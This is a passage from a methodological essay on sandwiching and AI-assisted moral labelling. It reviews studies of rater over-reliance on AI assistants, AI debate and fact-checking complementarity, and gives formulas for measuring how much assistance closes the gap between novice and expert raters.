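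Participants could have achieved the gain on exam questions by accepting the chatbot's answer whenever they didn't know the answer themselves, without evaluating anything it wrote. Suppose they knew 43% of the answers. If they guessed among four options on the rest, they would get about 57% right overall. If they instead accepted the chatbot's answers on the rest, and it was right on 57% of those questions, they would get about 75% right overall. Both figures are close to the real ones.

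*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found some evidence for this explanation. Participants were less likely to answer an exam question correctly if they had more than one exchange with the chatbot about it. But harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so difficulty could also explain this pattern.

### Assisted people who did worse than the assistant

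Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which that strategy would help little. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Few participants were likely to know the answers. Participants knew that the chatbot was right most of the time, and its own answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

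Participants got 55% right before talking to the chatbot and 71% afterwards. The chatbot alone scored 75%, significantly more than the assisted participants. A study that compared only assisted and unassisted people would have reported a large success and missed this difference.

Before the conversation, half of the participants read two arguments by the chatbot, one for each answer. This group scored 73% and the others 69%, and the researchers found no significant overall benefit. But people who read both arguments moved less toward the chatbot's own answer and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that last analysis, so it needs repeating, but it is still a reason to give moral raters considerations on both sides.

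More time and effort didn't solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw an AI answer to every question, again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. The group that also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up got 73% right, and the other group got 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues point to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A moral rater who reads a verdict first might likewise go back to Mira's story and notice mainly the details that support that verdict.

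### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity*, first published in 2025 and later revised, examines how to divide work between people and an AI system that is usually better than they are. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of them, people working alone on 75.1%, and a majority vote of several people on 80.6%.

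The AI was much less reliable when its confidence was low. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, the AI was right on 60.5% and the human majority on 71.3%. Replacing the AI's verdict with the human majority's on these 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the people judging the low-confidence sentences also saw evidence that the AI had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

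The researchers tried nine forms of help on the low-confidence sentences. Only search results with quoted evidence significantly improved accuracy. People given this help were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unassisted people. When the hidden verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were right 84% to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. Showing only the overall verdict and the AI's confidence also led people to rely too much on the AI.

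The benefit faded with practice. In a later round, the same pool of raters had become much better at the task, and individuals without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences. Showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone. The researchers acknowledge that experience may also explain some of the gain from 89.3% for unassisted votes to 91.3% for assisted votes, because the assisted votes came from a later round that was open to people who had already taken part.

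A study of moral labels should therefore measure how AI help affects raters when they start and again after several weeks. Dividing cases between the AI and people according to the AI's confidence is harder to transfer to moral labels. Russo and colleagues found that a model can be consistent even on dilemmas that split people evenly. A developer who kept the AI's verdict whenever it was consistent could remove people from the cases where their disagreement matters most.

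### Debates between AI systems

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers hope that lies will be harder to defend than the truth when an equally able opponent can expose them. They usually compare debate with a single adviser that argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this on factual claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people who shared the mainstream scientific view of the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person judged a claim, questioned one or more AI systems over three rounds, and judged the claim again.

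| Correct judgments | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all participants | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser, all participants | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Single adviser, mainstream participants | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Single adviser, sceptical participants | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. When a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% of people who had begun with the right answer still had it at the end. When the adviser argued for the right answer, 74.7% of those who had begun with the wrong one corrected themselves. The adviser was more persuasive when it was right, but an adviser that is wrong half the time cancels out its benefits. Most real assistants are wrong less often, so this comparison makes single advisers look worse than they would be in practice.

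In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those with a single adviser. However, the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower, and the final scores differ by 9 points with a margin of error of about 15. Combining several people's judgments after a debate in a confidence-weighted vote gave 65.3% accuracy, up from 45.8%, but having people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate.

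*Human-AI Complementarity* tested a one-round version of debate, which neither helped people when the AI's verdict was right nor hurt them when it was wrong. Participants had twice as much text to read as in any other condition, and the researchers suspect that many ignored it.

All of these experiments used questions with known answers. In Mira's case, one side could argue that she had a right to talk to her parents and the other that she owed Tom his privacy, without either saying anything false. Debate is supposed to work because an opponent can expose a lie, but once the facts are settled, there is no lie to expose. Debate could still help moral raters by catching a misstated deadline or making sure they hear both sides.

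### The share of the gap closed

A researcher can summarise a sandwiching experiment by asking how far help moves raters from their unassisted level toward the experts' level:

share of the gap closed = (A − U) / (E − U)

For moral labels, the researcher leaves out one expert from the panel at a time, as in the previous section. She measures how well the unassisted raters, the assisted raters and the left-out expert each agree with the remaining members, then averages each of the three results over all the rounds to get U, A and E, respectively.

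If U is 0.62, A is 0.68 and E is 0.74, the share is 0.06 / 0.12 = 0.5, so help has closed half the gap. But the formula breaks down when experts barely differ from ordinary raters:

| U | A | E | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 2.0 |
| 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 2.0 |

In the middle row, the help has the same effect as before, but the share is four times as large because E is only 0.65, which leaves hardly any gap between unassisted raters and experts. The share of 2.0 therefore doesn't mean that assisted raters are twice as good as experts. In the bottom row, help reduces agreement with the panel, but the share is still 2.0 because experts also agree with the panel less than unassisted raters do.

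Random error makes this worse. Suppose the margin of error on E − U is 0.04. In the top row, the experts' true advantage is then between 0.08 and 0.16, which gives an imprecise but usable share. In the middle row, it is between −0.01 and 0.07, and dividing by a number that may be zero can give almost any result. The researcher should always publish U, A and E themselves, and decide in advance how large the experts' advantage must be before calculating the share.

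The same formula applies to Bowman and colleagues' results, with accuracy in place of agreement. For individual participants, chatbot assistance closed 0.55 of the gap on exam questions and 0.63 on timed reading. But the expert estimates are for groups, so it is fairer to compare them with participants' combined answers. With a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 66.0% without help to 78.0% with it on the exam questions, and from 50.0% to 86.0% on the reading task. The shares of the gap closed are then 0.50 and 0.83, so the way a researcher combines labels can change the result considerably.

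It takes less work to check for a gap between ordinary raters and experts before testing any assistant. Hagendorff and Fabi recommend first checking that experts agree with one another, then measuring how well ordinary raters agree with them, and adding AI help only if ordinary raters fall short. They note that in two projects on rating summaries, researchers agreed with one another in only 60% and 73% of cases. Moral experts may well agree less often than that on contested cases.

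### When experts differ in values

No published experiment seems to have compared unassisted raters, assisted raters and held-back experts on the same moral cases, although one may exist. Of the closest studies, the experiment by Venerina and colleagues had no experts, and *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* had no unassisted group, because every participant received advice. The full comparison would raise problems that don't arise with exam questions.

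On an exam question, experts and novices both want the correct answer, and experts are better at finding it. A commenter on Cotra's post points out that people mostly agree on how to judge medical advice, and predicts harder problems where they don't agree on the standards. If philosophers call Mira's act "wrong" more often than ordinary raters do, they may have noticed the extension until Christmas when the raters missed it, or they may care more about privacy. Closing the gap would improve the labels in the first case, but in the second it would replace the raters' values with the philosophers'.

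The control group that reads a neutral restatement of the facts can help separate these explanations. Suppose its agreement with the panel is 0.70, compared with 0.62 for unassisted raters and 0.74 for experts. Two-thirds of the gap between unassisted raters and experts comes from facts that the raters had overlooked. The remaining 0.04 could reflect skill in weighing reasons or a difference in values, and the researcher has no similar way to tell which.

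Researchers can also create the "experts" from the same population as the raters. A reader of Cotra's post suggested creating non-experts by giving capable people too little time or too few facts, which is how Bowman and colleagues' reading task worked. For a moral version, the researcher could write out Mira's case at length, with months of messages between her and Tom, and randomly assign people to have two minutes, two minutes plus the assistant's considerations, or an hour. Random assignment should make the groups' values the same on average, so any gap between the groups should come from time and information. This design can't reveal a prejudice that the whole population shares, and an hour of reading doesn't give anyone a philosopher's training in argument.

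It does suit a developer who wants labels that express the raters' own values. Another reader of the post compared the non-expert to a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but not how to write one, and the AI system to a lawyer with the opposite problem. In that comparison, the right standard is a business owner who also knows the law. Likewise, the right standard for Ana's label is the label she would give with more time and information. A philosopher with other values is a poor substitute for her.

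### When the assistant already echoes the experts

Bowman and colleagues' rules forbid non-experts from using anything that the experts have written. This rule is hard to keep when the non-experts use a language model, because its training data probably includes philosophy papers, advice columns and ethics textbooks. In medicine this is no problem, since the purpose is to use what the model has learned from medical writing. But if the panel consists of philosophers and the assistant has learned views common among philosophers, assisted raters may agree with the panel because both draw on the same literature. Such agreement is weak evidence that the raters have reasoned well.

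The researcher can reduce the overlap by using new cases, withholding the panel's verdicts from whoever writes the assistant's instructions, and including some panel members trained outside academic ethics. Comparing the assistant's own labels with each panel member's also helps. If the assistant matches the philosophers much better than it matches the family mediators, assisted raters' agreement with the philosophers deserves less weight.

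It is also uncertain whether the assistant's ability falls between that of non-experts and experts, as sandwiching requires. In Zhu and Lazar's comparison, the models together listed more considerations than the philosophers did. Once a model surpasses every expert, Cotra suggests giving experts and non-experts the same help and seeing whether they reach the same results. Researchers can later check stock picks against the market, but moral labels cannot be checked this way, and the two groups may agree simply because they have read the same text.

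### Following the panel or following the assistant

Raters can move closer to the panel without understanding a case any better, by copying an assistant that agrees with the panel more than they do. If M is the assistant's own agreement with the panel, and raters copy its verdict on a random share c of cases, then

A = U + c × (M − U)

If U is 0.62, M is 0.74 and raters copy half the time, A is 0.68, the same value as in the example where help closed half the gap.

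The comparison with the assistant alone is therefore essential. If A is lower than M, as in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, the developer would get closer to the panel by using the assistant's labels without the raters. That may still be a bad idea if the labels are meant to record what people think. If A is higher than M, the raters are adding something beyond copying, which could raise A no further than M.

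A more direct check is to examine only the cases where the assistant disagrees with the panel's majority. When they agree, a rater who follows the assistant gives the same label as one who independently reaches the panel's verdict. When they disagree, a rater who must choose between "acceptable" and "wrong" will match either the assistant or the majority.

In an invented example, the assistant and the panel's majority agree on 150 of the 200 cases and disagree on 50. The table gives the share of raters' labels that match the panel's majority.

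| | Assistant and panel agree | Assistant and panel disagree | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted raters | 70% | 50% | 65% |
| Assisted raters who copy 40% of verdicts | 82% | 30% | 69% |
| Assisted raters who understand the cases better | 74% | 54% | 69% |

In both assisted groups, agreement with the panel rises from 65% to 69% overall. But where the assistant and the panel disagree, the raters who copy the assistant match the panel much less often than before, while the raters whose understanding of the cases improved match it slightly more often.

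With fifty cases, five raters per case and the intraclass correlation of 0.4 used earlier, each percentage in that column has a margin of error of about 10 points. The drop from 50% to 30% would probably show up, but the rise from 50% to 54% would not. A researcher who wants to rely on this check should use the assistant's own labels to find more such cases, and have the panel judge them before any rater does.

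A low score on these cases doesn't always mean that the assistant misled the raters. The panel will have split five to four on many of them, and a slightly different panel would have sided with the assistant. The researcher should therefore repeat the calculation using only cases where the panel had a clear majority. If 80% of unassisted raters' labels already match the assistant's verdict on some group of cases, the public and the assistant may share a view that the panel rejects. The assisted raters' agreement with the assistant would then not be evidence of copying. The researcher can also read the reasons that the panel, the assistant and the raters gave for each case. If the assistant and the assisted raters all overlooked the extension until Christmas, the raters were probably following the assistant. If everyone mentioned the extension and still disagreed about Mira, the panel's verdict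 is one more considered opinion, and moving away from it isn't necessarily a mistake.
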